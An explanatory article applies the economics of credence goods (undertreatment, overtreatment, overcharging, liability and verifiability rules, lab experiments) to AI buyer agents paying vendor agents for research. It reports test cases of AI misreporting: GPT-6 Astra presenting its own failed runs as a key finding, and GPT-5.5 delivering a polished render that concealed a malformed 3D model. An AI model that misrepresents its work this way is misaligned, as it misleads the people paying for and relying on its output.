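# Verifying quality when an AI agent buys unverifiable work from another agent

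## Why bought research is hard to judge

AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. They search the web and write and run code, and since 2025 some can also pay for what they use. A firm can give an agent a budget to buy data, software or analysis from another firm's agent. The *buyer agent* commissions and pays for the work on behalf of a person or firm, its *principal*. The *vendor agent* sells the work, and the term here also covers the operator who earns the money.

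A buyer that could easily judge a piece of analysis could often have produced it, and would have had little reason to pay for it. Bought analysis is therefore often a *credence good*, the economists' term for a good or service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry after a repair is done and paid for, because they may have been charged for work that nobody did or that they did not need.

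### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns their quality. She can inspect a search good, such as a coat, before paying, but learns the quality of an experience good, such as a bottle of wine, only by using it. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality remains uncertain even after use.

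Agents buy search goods, experience goods and credence goods. A table of exchange rates is a search good if the seller shows the columns, the dates and a few sample rows in advance. A script that converts invoices into an accounting system's format is an experience good because the buyer agent can run it on last month's invoices and find out within seconds whether it works. An assessment of whether a supplier is about to go bankrupt is a credence good.

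Suppose a manufacturer is about to prepay a large order of castings, and its buyer agent commissions an assessment of the foundry's solvency. A light search may be enough if the latest accounts are recent and healthy and the insolvency register is clean. But if the foundry has lent its cash to a sister company, pledged its machines to two banks and stopped paying its suppliers, only a deep investigation will find the trouble. The vendor agent learns which search is needed once it starts looking, but the buyer agent cannot tell.

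Even after receiving the research, the buyer agent can't easily tell how thorough it was. A quick search and a deep investigation can both lead to the conclusion that a foundry is solvent. If the foundry survives the year, as most firms do, that conclusion turns out to be right regardless of how much work the vendor did. If the foundry fails, a careful vendor might have missed the signs too. The buyer agent could repeat the investigation and compare the results, but then the principal would pay for it twice.

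### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

A seller can exploit this ignorance in three ways, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) illustrate with a leaking car cooler in *Credence goods in the literature*. *Undertreatment* means doing less than the problem needs, as when a mechanic replaces only the gasket although the cooler itself is broken, and the leak comes back. *Overtreatment* means doing more than the problem needs, such as replacing the whole cooler when a new gasket would have been enough. *Overcharging* means billing for more than was done, such as fitting a gasket but charging for a cooler.

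In research, undertreatment means selling a quick search as an investigation. The vendor agent reads the foundry's accounts, skips the court records and the loans to the sister company, and delivers a confident verdict. A badly repaired car leaks within a few days, but a bad assessment may go unnoticed until the foundry closes while still holding the prepayment.

Overtreatment is answering a simple question with a long investigation. Suppose a large listed parent guarantees all the foundry's debts. One sentence saying so would have answered the principal's question, but the vendor agent models the foundry's cash flow under six scenarios. The vendor agent did the work, and it may be correct, but the principal didn't need it. A report's length doesn't show how much work went into it, since a language model can stretch a thin search to forty pages for very little money. A vendor agent that does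 this and bills for an investigation is overcharging.

The clearest case of overcharging is a bill for reasoning that the vendor agent never did. Language models work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. This text costs money to generate, and a customer who sees only the finished report cannot tell how much of it there was. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models the same 76 financial research questions and a small budget for buying data. Running the model accounted for between 58.4% and 99.9% of total spending. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of less than one cent per question on data and $2.20 on its own computation, so receipts for purchased data would cover well under 1% of the cost of such an answer.

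Receipts are also a poor guide to quality. On one question in the same test, two models each spent three cents on three web searches. One earned full marks, and the other missed the correct answer and scored zero.

The three frauds do different damage. Undertreatment wastes nearly all the resources the vendor spends, because the buyer gets almost no benefit. Overtreatment wastes the work beyond what the buyer needed. Overcharging at first only moves money from buyer to seller, but Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that buyers who fear it may pay for extra opinions, postpone the purchase or leave the market. A vendor agent can also combine undertreatment and overcharging by making a light search when the foundry needed a deep one and charging for the deep one.

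### How this differs from the market for lemons

George Akerlof's 1970 market for lemons is the best-known account of hidden quality in economics, but it describes a different problem from that of buying research. In his used-car market, each seller knows whether his car is good. Buyers cannot tell, so they offer a price based on the average car's quality. Owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price, so the average quality falls, the price falls with it, and poor cars drive good ones out of the market.

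The car in that story is finished before the buyer arrives. Its quality does not depend on the buyer, and the seller does not advise her on what she needs. In a credence-goods market, the seller is also the expert who determines what the customer requires (Emons, 1997, *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*). The seller then chooses how much work to do after learning how much the case calls for, and can serve one customer honestly and cheat the next.

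A vendor agent that sells a ready-made report on the foundry from a catalogue is close to Akerlof's used-car dealer, while one that writes a report to order is closer to the mechanic. Inspection before sale does little for a report written to order, because the report does not exist yet. However, Emons showed that buyers who observe prices and market shares can infer what a seller stands to gain by cheating, which makes markets with honest sellers possible.

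### Incapable, mistaken or dishonest

Bad research does not always involve fraud. A vendor agent may be unable to do better, may not know that it is wrong, or may save effort on purpose, and the buyer agent receives the same poor report in each case.

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, measures AI agents' ability by how often human evaluators judge their work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as that of the professionals who originally did it. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. When the index appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scores 41.3% at its high-effort setting, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports scores between 17.9% and 21.3% for three other recent models.

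That is a large increase, but more than half of the projects still fall below the standard a paying client would accept. The projects include computer-aided design, architecture, video, audio, web applications and data analysis. Only the data analysis resembles commissioned research, so the figure cannot be read as the chance that a solvency assessment is sound. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* analyzed slightly older models and found that their success rate did not fall as projects took the human professional longer. A buyer agent therefore cannot assume that small jobs are safer than large ones.

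Closer to the foundry case are the tests at Epoch AI, a research institute that gave models its own office work, including data analysis and the planning of experiments. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65% of the criteria the institute applies to its employees. Every one of the tasks would have gone back for revision, or into the bin, had a person submitted it. A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and again no model reached the employee standard, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

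In the Epoch tests, an agent also failed to detect its own error. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their work, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of the report would have seen a clear result backed by data. The Center for AI Safety likewise found that worker agents tend to overrate their own output, and that adding a separate critic agent improved the work. Asking a vendor agent whether it is confident will not expose this sort of error, because it may well report confidence in a wrong result.

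The economics of credence goods addresses sellers who deliberately save effort, but tests of AI agents show less of this behavior. In the closest example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was asked for an architect's renders of a redesigned bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was a malformed lump. GPT-5.5 earned nothing by the substitution, and it may have been covering for a lack of skill rather than saving effort.

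The money at stake is easier to establish than a seller's motive. In the test by Chen and colleagues, an answer from Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the best research scores, cost $2.21 on average, including data. An answer from GPT-6 Luna, which did badly on the payment tasks, cost under three cents. An operator who advertised the first model and secretly ran the second would save almost 99% of the cost of each answer. The agent itself need not be dishonest, since the operator chooses the model and limits its effort.

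These causes are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A fine can make a lazy vendor work harder, but it can't help a vendor that lacks the ability. A trial task shows what a vendor agent can do when it tries, but it is little evidence of how hard the agent will try on later orders.

### How agents find and pay one another

Several technical standards make such purchases possible. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to discover and use outside tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another and receive the result. Operators also list their agents in public registries, where both real and fake customers can leave feedback.

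The most widely deployed open payment protocol, x402, does not check the quality of what is bought. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. An agent requests a paid resource, and the server replies with its terms and the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which gives the protocol its name. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer the price, usually in USDC, a digital token that tracks the dollar. An intermediary, called the facilitator, submits the authorisation to a blockchain and covers the network fee. Developers have learned to withhold delivery until the payment settles, after which a disappointed buyer cannot reverse it.

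The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace for AI agents to developers on 30 June 2026, after a private trial with fifty early providers, as Ramesh (2026) reported in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*. In one part, builders list agents with their services and prices. In the other, agents post tasks and "pay only when results are delivered", as The Block quoted OKX in *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Payment on delivery protects a buyer from a vendor that delivers nothing, but not from one that delivers a finished-looking report based on ten minutes' work.

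The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* lists CoinAnk and CertiK among the first sellers on OKX's marketplace. CoinAnk sells live market data by the query, and CertiK assesses whether a crypto wallet or token is safe before an agent deals with it. Market data is easier to check than a safety assessment because the buyer can compare it with another feed. If a token turns out to be harmless, the buyer never learns how closely anyone looked at it, which is the same problem as with the foundry's assessment.

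### How much trade there is

Many agents are registered, but the total value of recorded sales is small. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered agent identities in August 2026. They also found 11.64 million x402 payments over 30 days on Base, one of the main blockchains for such payments, worth a total of $639,049. Sellers outnumbered buyers by about five to one. Their checks confirm that a payment took place, but not that the payer and payee were independent of each other.

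Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, the payer and payee were provably the same wallet or part of a closed circle of wallets. Another 64% moved within clusters of wallets that showed signs of a common origin, such as the same source of funds. They could only narrow the value of independent trade to between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the sum that demonstrably reached a service in the main public catalogue from outside any such cluster. The catalogue advertised 25,163 resources on Base, which traced back to 811 payees, and only 249 of those had ever earned at least ten dollars.

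Other estimates are more favorable. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a study with the data firm Artemis, puts x402 trade at $15.0 million from May 2025 to April 2026, after removing the fake and test payments it could identify. Four Pillars (2026), a crypto research firm, cites Artemis data in which the artificial share of transactions fell from about 90% in the early days to between 20% and 30%. The estimates may differ partly because they treat payments inside a cluster differently. Some of those payments could come from real customers of a platform that holds wallets for them. Even the highest of these figures is tiny compared with any human market for professional services.

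The share of this money that bought research is unknown, because a blockchain payment records who paid whom and how much, but not what for. The payment sizes suggest that the share is small. The average payment in Jin and colleagues' data is about five cents, which would cover an answer from GPT-6 Luna but only a fortieth of the cost of one from Claude Fable 5.2. That average could include a few large commissions, but most of the payments look like single requests for data. The models in the *Agent Money Benchmark* also bought data, such as prices, company filings and web searches, and did the analysis themselves.

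## How prices and rules decide whether a seller is honest

Whether a vendor that knows more than its buyer gains by cheating depends on what it earns on each kind of work and on which of the three frauds the market's rules fail to prevent. By the early 2000s economists had built many models of this problem, but similar-looking models gave contradictory answers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reproduced most of those answers with one simple model by dropping its assumptions one at a time. When all the assumptions hold, prices alone make fraud unprofitable in the model.

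### Four buyers and four vendors

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) assigned numerical values to the model for a laboratory experiment in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Erlei and Meub (2026) used the same values in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* for markets in which language models trade with one another.

In the foundry example, four manufacturers each want to know whether a foundry is solvent before they prepay an order. Half of the foundries are simple cases that a light search can settle, and the rest are hard cases that need a deep investigation. A reliable answer is worth 10 points to the buyer and an unreliable one is worth nothing. The light search costs the vendor 2 points and the deep investigation costs 6. A deep investigation also settles a simple case, but wastes 4 points. A buyer that goes without an assessment earns 1.6 points, perhaps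 by placing a smaller order with a foundry it already knows.

Each of four vendors posts two prices in whole points, one for each service. Each buyer compares the prices and either stays out or picks a vendor, which it then cannot leave. The vendor learns, free of charge and without error, whether the buyer's case is simple or hard. It then performs one of the two services and charges one of its two prices. A vendor can serve all four buyers, and in Erlei and Meub's version a vendor that attracts none earns nothing. Everyone knows the costs and the odds and cares only about their own earnings, and a vendor that would earn the same whether or not it cheats is honest.

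If every buyer got the right service, the average job would cost 4 points and create a net gain of 6, so four buyers and their vendors could share at most 24 points.

### No rule

Suppose the buyer cannot see which service the vendor performed and has no claim against the vendor if the answer is unreliable. The vendor then profits most by always making a light search and charging the higher of its two prices, because a deep investigation would add 4 points to its costs and nothing to its income.

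Buyers foresee this. If the higher price is *p*, a buyer gains 10 − *p* in a simple case and loses *p* in a hard one, for an average of 5 − *p*. That beats the 1.6 from staying out only if the price is 3 or less. Competition pushes the price down to 3 and no further, because a vendor earns 1 point per sale at that price and nothing at 2. Each sale then yields an expected 2 points for the buyer and 1 for the vendor, or 12 points across the four sales. The other 12 are lost because half of the buyers pay for a search that could not have found the trouble.

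A vendor that wants to do the work properly cannot avoid this outcome. It would have to charge 5 to cover its average cost of 4 and earn the same profit of 1 point. But the buyer cannot distinguish it from a vendor that charges 5, spends 2 and keeps 3. The buyer expects to earn nothing from the second vendor, so it declines the deal.

Even the poor trade at a price of 3 can disappear. In one version of the experiment, Dulleck and colleagues matched each buyer with a single vendor and let vendors as well as buyers earn 1.6 points by not trading. Theory then predicts no trade, because the highest price a buyer would accept leaves the vendor with only 1 point.

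### Verifiability

If the buyer can see which service the vendor performed, but not whether it was the right one, the vendor must charge the price of that service and so cannot overcharge. It can still perform the wrong service, and it will choose whichever has the higher markup.

Erlei and Meub compare the possible offers. A vendor that charges 2 for the light search and 7 for the deep investigation earns nothing on the first and 1 point on the second, so it always investigates deeply. Its buyers get a reliable answer for 7 and gain 3 points. With prices of 3 and 6, the markups are reversed, so the vendor always does the light search and its buyers gain 5 − 3 = 2 points on average. With prices of 3 and 7, the vendor earns 1 point on either job, so it has no reason to pick the wrong one. Its buyers get a reliable answer every time at an average price of 5 and gain 5 points on average.

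Buyers know the costs, so they can do this arithmetic before they choose, and they all go to a vendor with equal markups. A vendor with unequal markups also has a reason to change its prices. If it always investigates deeply, it wastes 4 points on every simple case, or 2 points per buyer on average. If it switches to equal markups, it avoids that waste and can share the saving with its buyers. The four sales then yield the full 24 points.

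Competition here determines how buyer and vendor divide the gain, but the vendor would be honest without it. When each buyer faces only one vendor, the predicted prices are 6 and 10. Both markups are then 4 points, so the vendor still does the right job, though the buyer keeps only 2 points instead of 5.

Equal markups remove the vendor's reason to cheat without adding a reason to be honest. The result therefore assumes that a vendor with nothing to gain either way provides the right treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that without this assumption there are also outcomes in which buyers expect vendors to mistreat them even at equal markups. They consider these outcomes implausible, and note that slight guilt about providing the wrong treatment would have the same effect as the assumption.

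### Liability

Suppose instead that the vendor must solve the problem, but the buyer cannot see how it does so. In a hard case, the vendor has to investigate deeply. In a simple case, it does only the light search, because a deep investigation would cost more without increasing its revenue. It charges the higher of its two prices in both cases.

Buyers expect this and look only at the higher price. The vendor's average cost is 4, so competition brings that price down to 5. The vendor gains 3 on each simple case and loses 1 on each hard case, for an average profit of 1. The buyer pays 5 for a reliable answer and comes out 5 ahead. The price list may still show a lower price for light searches, but nobody pays it. In the model's terms, the vendor overcharges every buyer with a simple case, but the buyers lose nothing because they expected to pay 5.

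| Rule | Price paid | Work done | Buyer earns | Vendor earns per sale | Total for four buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Always a light search | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 or 7 | Whatever the case needs | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | 5 | Whatever the case needs | 5 | 1 | 24 |

If both rules apply, vendors have more freedom in setting prices. The deep investigation must not have the higher markup, but it can have a lower one because liability already rules out undertreatment. Prices of 5 and 5, 4 and 6, or 3 and 7 all lead to honest work at the same average price.

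### Flat fees, hourly rates and tokens

Few vendors of research post separate prices for a light search and a deep investigation. Most charge a flat fee, bill by the hour or by the token (the unit of text by which model providers charge), or charge their costs plus a fee. Each of these schemes still implies a markup on each service, and the vendor is tempted to favor the service with the higher markup.

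With a flat fee of 5 points, the vendor earns 3 points on a light search and loses 1 on a deep investigation. This is the efficient price if the vendor is liable, but without liability it gives the vendor a reason to skimp, whether or not the buyer can see the work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer apply this reasoning to American health maintenance organizations, which treat their members for a fixed payment. This gives the organizations good reason to avoid unnecessary treatment, but patients complain of being denied expensive treatment they need, and some of the organizations have obtained relief from liability.

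A flat fee is safer when the vendor has already paid for computing capacity that would otherwise stand idle, because it saves nothing by doing less. Emons modeled sellers of this kind in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*. When they have spare capacity, both services cost them nothing extra to provide, the prices of the two are equal, and the sellers are honest. A vendor that pays a model provider for every token, however, saves money on each token it leaves out.

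Billing by the hour or the token tempts the vendor in the other direction, toward doing or billing for more work than the buyer needs. Suppose a vendor charges its computing costs plus 25%, which comes to 2.50 points for the light search and 7.50 for the deep investigation. Its profit is 0.50 points on the light search and 1.50 on the deep investigation. The vendor will therefore investigate every foundry deeply if buyers can see the work. Otherwise, it will make a light search and bill for a deep one.

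Dulleck and Kerschbamer nevertheless read the uniform hourly rates of car workshops as a sign of equal markups. The two views are compatible because a workshop's time may be scarce. A mechanic with a full order book who spends three unnecessary hours on one car loses three paid hours on another, so he gains nothing, whereas an idle mechanic gains three hours' pay. Their advice to car owners, only partly in jest, is to choose an expert with a long queue. This advice is of little use with vendor agents, which seldom have a queue because their operators can usually rent more computing power and run more copies. Hourly and token rates therefore give an operator much the same incentive to do unnecessary work as the idle mechanic has.

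Charging cost plus a fixed fee comes closest to the model's solution. With a fee of 1 point, the prices are exactly 3 and 7. Insurance brokers and travel agents often work similarly, earning about the same whichever product the customer buys. The buyer must be able to check the cost. Otherwise the vendor can spend 2 points, report a cost of 6 and collect 7.

The buyer also needs to know what each service should cost the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "a very strong assumption". *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Hilger in which sellers' costs are private, so buyers cannot tell from the prices whether the markups are equal, and mistreatment returns. A buyer agent can look up the list price of a well-known model, but it may not know which model the vendor runs, what discount the vendor gets, or how many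 attempts the job took.

Equal markups can also look unfair, because a fee of 1 point adds 50% to the cost of a light search but only 17% to the cost of a deep investigation. Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubt that car owners would accept the same absolute profit on a fuse as on an engine, and expect them to speak badly of a garage that charged it. A buyer agent told to avoid high percentage margins would make the same mistake and steer its principal toward vendors with an incentive to sell the larger job.

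### When buyers differ

In the model, all buyers are equally likely to have a hard case and value a reliable answer equally. If buyers differ, a vendor with market power can profit by giving good advice to some and poor advice to others.

Suppose some manufacturers buy mostly from large listed foundries with clean accounts, and others from family firms with tangled finances. The vendor cannot tell which kind of manufacturer it is dealing with. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the vendor will offer two packages. One includes an honest diagnosis, at a price attractive only to buyers who expect a simple case. The other gives every buyer a deep investigation at a reduced price, without a serious diagnosis first. Buyers who expect a hard case choose the second package, and some of them pay for an investigation they did not need. The honest package at a lower price would serve them better, but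 the vendor does not offer it because the first group would switch to it too.

The damage depends on how the buyers differ. When they differ in the expected cost of serving them, vendors do too much work, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023) confirm in *Too Much or Too Little?*. When buyers differ in how much they value a solution, some get too little work. Both distortions disappear when vendors compete on price without limits on capacity, because the prices of both services then fall to cost. A vendor can still have market power in a crowded market, for example if buyers find it hard to compare vendors or tend to stay with the one they know.

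### When buyers can take the diagnosis elsewhere

In the model, commitment means that the buyer accepts the recommended service from the vendor that made the diagnosis. This is realistic when a mechanic has already taken the buyer's gearbox apart, but less so for a buyer agent, which can send the same documents to several vendors.

If buyers can see the work, nothing changes when they are free to leave. The prices of 3 and 7 are each close to cost, so a buyer has little to gain from a second vendor. The liability solution is more vulnerable to buyers leaving, because its single price of 5 makes buyers with simple cases subsidize those with hard ones. Wolinsky showed in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (1993) that such a market splits into specialists.

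In the foundry example, suppose each diagnosis takes time and preparation worth 1 point to the buyer, so that an assessment at the single price comes to a total of 6 points. One vendor now offers light searches for 3 points and prices deep investigations too high for anyone to accept. Liability prevents it from selling a light search in a hard case, so it tells those buyers the truth and sends them away. For a buyer that tries this specialist first, the total is 4 points in a simple case. In a hard case it is 7, made up of 1 for the first diagnosis and 6 at another vendor. The average is 5.50 points, half a point less than an assessment at the single price.

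The other vendors then get only hard cases, which cost them 6 each, so they have to raise their price to 7. The buyers' average bill rises to 6.50, half a point more than before the specialist arrived, because every buyer with a hard case now pays for two diagnoses. No vendor can bring back the old price alone, since buyers would still try the specialist first and bring only their hard cases to the vendor charging 5. With these numbers, the single price survives only if a diagnosis costs the buyer at least 2 points. Buyer agents that can approach vendors cheaply would make the single price harder to sustain.

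A marketplace could prevent the undercutting by fixing prices within a narrow range, but then overcharging returns. In one outcome Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe, vendors sometimes present a simple case as a hard one, and buyers sometimes reject the expensive recommendation and pay for a second diagnosis. The risk of losing the sale limits the fraud but doesn't end it. According to *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (2026), experts may also overstate the problem when they set their prices freely and buyers compare offers one after another.

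Buyers may also return to a vendor that has already failed them. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which some experts are honest, others are opportunists, and returning to the first expert costs less than finding a new one. An opportunist can sell a cheap treatment for a serious problem, wait for it to fail, and then sell the same customer the expensive treatment. By then the customer knows the expert cheated, but returns anyway because every expert would now recommend the expensive treatment and the first is the cheapest to reach.

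Equal markups do not prevent this tactic. At prices of 3 and 7, a vendor that runs a light search on a hard case before the deep investigation earns 2 points instead of 1, and the buyer pays 10 instead of 7. A research vendor could do this by reporting that the first search was inconclusive and recommending a second stage. Xu and colleagues also find that a larger share of honest experts can leave customers worse off, because customers become more trusting and the remaining opportunists can cheat them more easily.

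### When the diagnosis is costly or wrong

In research, diagnosing how much work is needed usually takes effort itself. A car mechanic may need ten minutes to see whether a part is broken, but a vendor agent has to read a foundry's accounts, look for related companies and check the registers to know whether the foundry needs a deep investigation. By then the agent has done much of that investigation.

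The argument for equal markups is weaker when diagnosis has a cost. Suppose a proper diagnosis costs the vendor half a point. At prices of 3 and 7, the vendor earns 1 point on either service before that cost, so it can skip the diagnosis, choose a service at random and keep the half point. It has no reason to find out what the foundry needs, even though it has no reason to lie about it. Liability gives the vendor a reason to diagnose. A liable vendor that skips the diagnosis has to investigate every foundry deeply to be safe, at a cost of 6, whereas diagnosing first lowers its average cost to 4.50.

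Shopping around makes the problem worse. In *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) study experts whose diagnostic effort is costly and invisible to buyers, and find that price competition discourages that effort. A buyer may also take a careful vendor's diagnosis to a cheaper vendor. If a vendor agent explains in its proposal that the foundry has lent money to a sister company and that someone should trace the loans, a discount vendor can start from there without having done the work of discovering the problem.

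Even a vendor that tries can misjudge the case. Liu and colleagues extend the model to experts who differ in diagnostic ability, which buyers cannot observe. In the foundry example, a vendor that always recognizes the type of case creates 6 points per buyer. One that is right 80% of the time and acts on its diagnosis creates 5, because it searches only lightly in one of every five hard cases. A vendor that is right less than 60% of the time would create more by ignoring its diagnosis and investigating every foundry deeply, which always creates 4.

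Equal markups no longer guarantee the best outcome in such a market. An expert with poor judgment can post the same prices as a good one and follow an unreliable diagnosis when it would be better to ignore it. In other outcomes, good and poor experts alike give everyone the expensive treatment, or everyone the cheap one, so better diagnosis is worthless because nobody acts on it. Giving a vendor agent a more capable model therefore does not necessarily lead to better-chosen work. In Liu and colleagues' model, making experts' ability visible, for instance through certification, never reduces efficiency and may improve it. Small fines for insufficient treatment also help if someone can verify that the treatment failed.

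A second opinion may not expose the errors either. *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2023) finds that when experts get better at recognizing minor problems, they may also fraudulently recommend the major treatment more often, which can cancel out the improvement. An earlier version of *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* concluded that when experts make diagnostic errors, each buyer's search tends to raise the price for all buyers.

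### Failures the buyer never discovers

In the model, a buyer needs either a cheap or an expensive service and gets one of the two. The buyer is dissatisfied only when it needed the expensive service and got the cheap one. For example, if a mechanic does a cheap repair on a car that needed an expensive one, the car still does not start, so the owner learns at once both what the car needed and what the mechanic did.

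The manufacturer in the foundry example often gets no such signal, because a foundry may deliver the castings despite its hidden debts. In their 2011 paper, Dulleck and colleagues distinguish repairs and medical treatment from goods such as organic food, where the buyer knows what it wants but can't observe what it gets or any benefit from it. Buyers of research often have both problems, because they don't know how much investigation they need and may never learn whether they got enough.

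This matters even in the market without rules, where buyers protected themselves by expecting a light search and refusing to pay more than 3 points. Buyers in the model already know what to expect, but real buyers have to learn it, mostly from bad experiences. A buyer agent that has commissioned fifty assessments and never noticed a failure may go on paying 5 points for light searches. On average it would earn nothing from them, compared with 1.6 points without any assessment.

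Liability is weakened most when failures go undiscovered or can't be proved. A vendor saves 4 points by skimping on a hard case. If the buyer discovered and proved every failure, a penalty slightly above 4 points would deter skimping. If the buyer discovers and proves only one failure in five, the penalty has to exceed 20 points, twice what a reliable answer was worth. At one in fifty, it has to exceed 200. The same problem weakens the small fines in the model of Liu and colleagues, and any threat to take business elsewhere after a bad result.

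If work is verifiable, meaning the buyer can see what was done, equal markups remove the reason to skimp even if nobody ever finds out what became of the foundry. A garage can hand over the broken part as evidence of a repair, but a vendor agent can hand over a description of a deep investigation without having carried one out.

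## What happens in human markets for expert services

In the model, either verifiability or liability is enough to make sellers honest. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 936 students who traded for real money. Liability worked nearly as well as predicted, but verifiability had almost no effect. Economists have also gone undercover as taxi passengers, motorists and patients to find out how often working experts cheat and whom they cheat.

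### The laboratory experiment

The students traded in groups of four buyers and four sellers and kept the same role for 16 rounds. The values were the same as in the foundry example, with the two services costing 2 and 6 points, and both sellers and buyers earned 1.6 points if they did not trade. Four points were worth one euro, and the students took home 14 euros on average.

Dulleck and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four conditions: whether sellers were liable, whether buyers could verify the work, whether buyers could choose among the four sellers, and whether they could recognize a seller from earlier rounds. In the four basic markets, the software matched each buyer with a random, anonymous seller in every round. Afterward the buyer learned her earnings, from which she could tell whether the seller had solved her problem and what the seller had charged.

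| Rule | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | Impossible | 81% |

The undertreatment rate is calculated among buyers who needed the expensive service, and the overcharging rate among buyers who needed and got the cheap one. Efficiency is the buyers' and sellers' combined gain over staying out of the market, as a share of the maximum possible gain. Theory predicted no trade in the first row and full efficiency in the other three.

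The market with no rule did not collapse, partly because some sellers were honest even when it lowered their earnings. In that market, 27% of sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds. Buyers still earned less than the 1.6 points per round they would have received by staying out, averaging 1.00 with no rule and 1.06 with verifiability.

Buyers were slow to learn this because their bad experiences came irregularly. A buyer with a simple problem can't be undertreated, and a buyer with a hard one sometimes met an honest seller. Buyers were still less likely to trade in the next round after undertreatment (32%) than after the seller had solved their problem (57%).

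Overcharging was common but cost buyers little. Sellers usually set their two prices close together, so an overcharged buyer lost a point or two, while an undertreated buyer lost the whole 10 points a solution was worth. Overtreatment was rare, at 2% to 6% in the basic markets.

The software in this experiment enforced liability perfectly by making undertreatment impossible, so no buyer had to discover a failure or prove it to anyone. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a real court often can't measure whether a treatment succeeded, even when the patient knows. The 84% is therefore an estimate of what a market gains when undertreatment stops, and a contract or a court that stops only some of it will achieve less. Verifiability was also enforced perfectly, so its failure is hard to attribute to weak enforcement.

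### Why seeing the work did not help

Verifiability works in the model because sellers choose the same markup on both services. In the experiment, they did so in only about 4% of cases. Their most common offer was 6 points for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one. If the seller did honest work at those prices, she and the buyer would each earn 3 points on average, so the offer looks fair. But the seller makes 4 points on the cheap service and only 2 on the expensive one, so she profits from undertreatment.

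Equal markups did not guarantee honest work either. Some sellers charged 4 points for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, which earned them 2 points either way. When the buyer had a simple problem, 38% of these sellers still provided the expensive service. This reduced the buyer's earnings from 6 points to 2, so the buyer no longer earned more than the seller.

*The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes a follow-up with 128 participants that examined sellers' motives. Fewer than a quarter cared only about their own earnings. Others gave up points to help the buyer, and some were envious or spiteful. Kind sellers improve a market with no rule, because the predicted outcome there is already the worst possible. In a market with verifiability, equal markups let envious sellers hurt a buyer without lowering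 their own earnings, so they make the outcome worse. Under liability, neither type can change the outcome much.

Because students are not professional experts, Beck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 96 car mechanics as sellers. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, liability again raised efficiency, while verifiability again did not. The mechanics overtreated more than the students at first, perhaps out of professional habit, but the difference faded over the rounds.

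### Choosing among sellers and remembering them

Letting buyers choose among four sellers cut prices by about two points. With liability, competition raised buyers' average earnings from 2.12 to 4.56 points, and 99% of buyers traded. With no rule, competition raised trade from 45% to 73% but left efficiency about the same, because the undertreatment rate was 73%. In a 320-person experiment that Kerschbamer and Sutter also review, Mimra and colleagues found more undertreatment and overcharging when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed.

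With no rule and no choice of seller, letting buyers recognize their past sellers raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. But undertreatment did not fall, and buyers still earned less than they would have by staying out of the market. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that sellers' chance to build a reputation made buyers too trusting. Buyers knew only their own history with a seller, not other buyers' experiences.

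The best result without liability came from combining verifiability, choice and recognition, which reduced undertreatment to 36% and raised efficiency from 16% to 46%. That efficiency was still far below what liability achieved on its own.

### How researchers establish the truth

Wrong advice is easier to identify in a laboratory, where the software assigns each buyer's need, than in the field, where researchers must first work out what the expert should have done.

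One way to detect unnecessary repairs is to plant a fault. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes how Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter had testers take computers with the same defective memory module to 61 repair shops in Austria and follow the same script in each. Because the researchers knew what was wrong with each machine, they could recognize any other repair as unnecessary.

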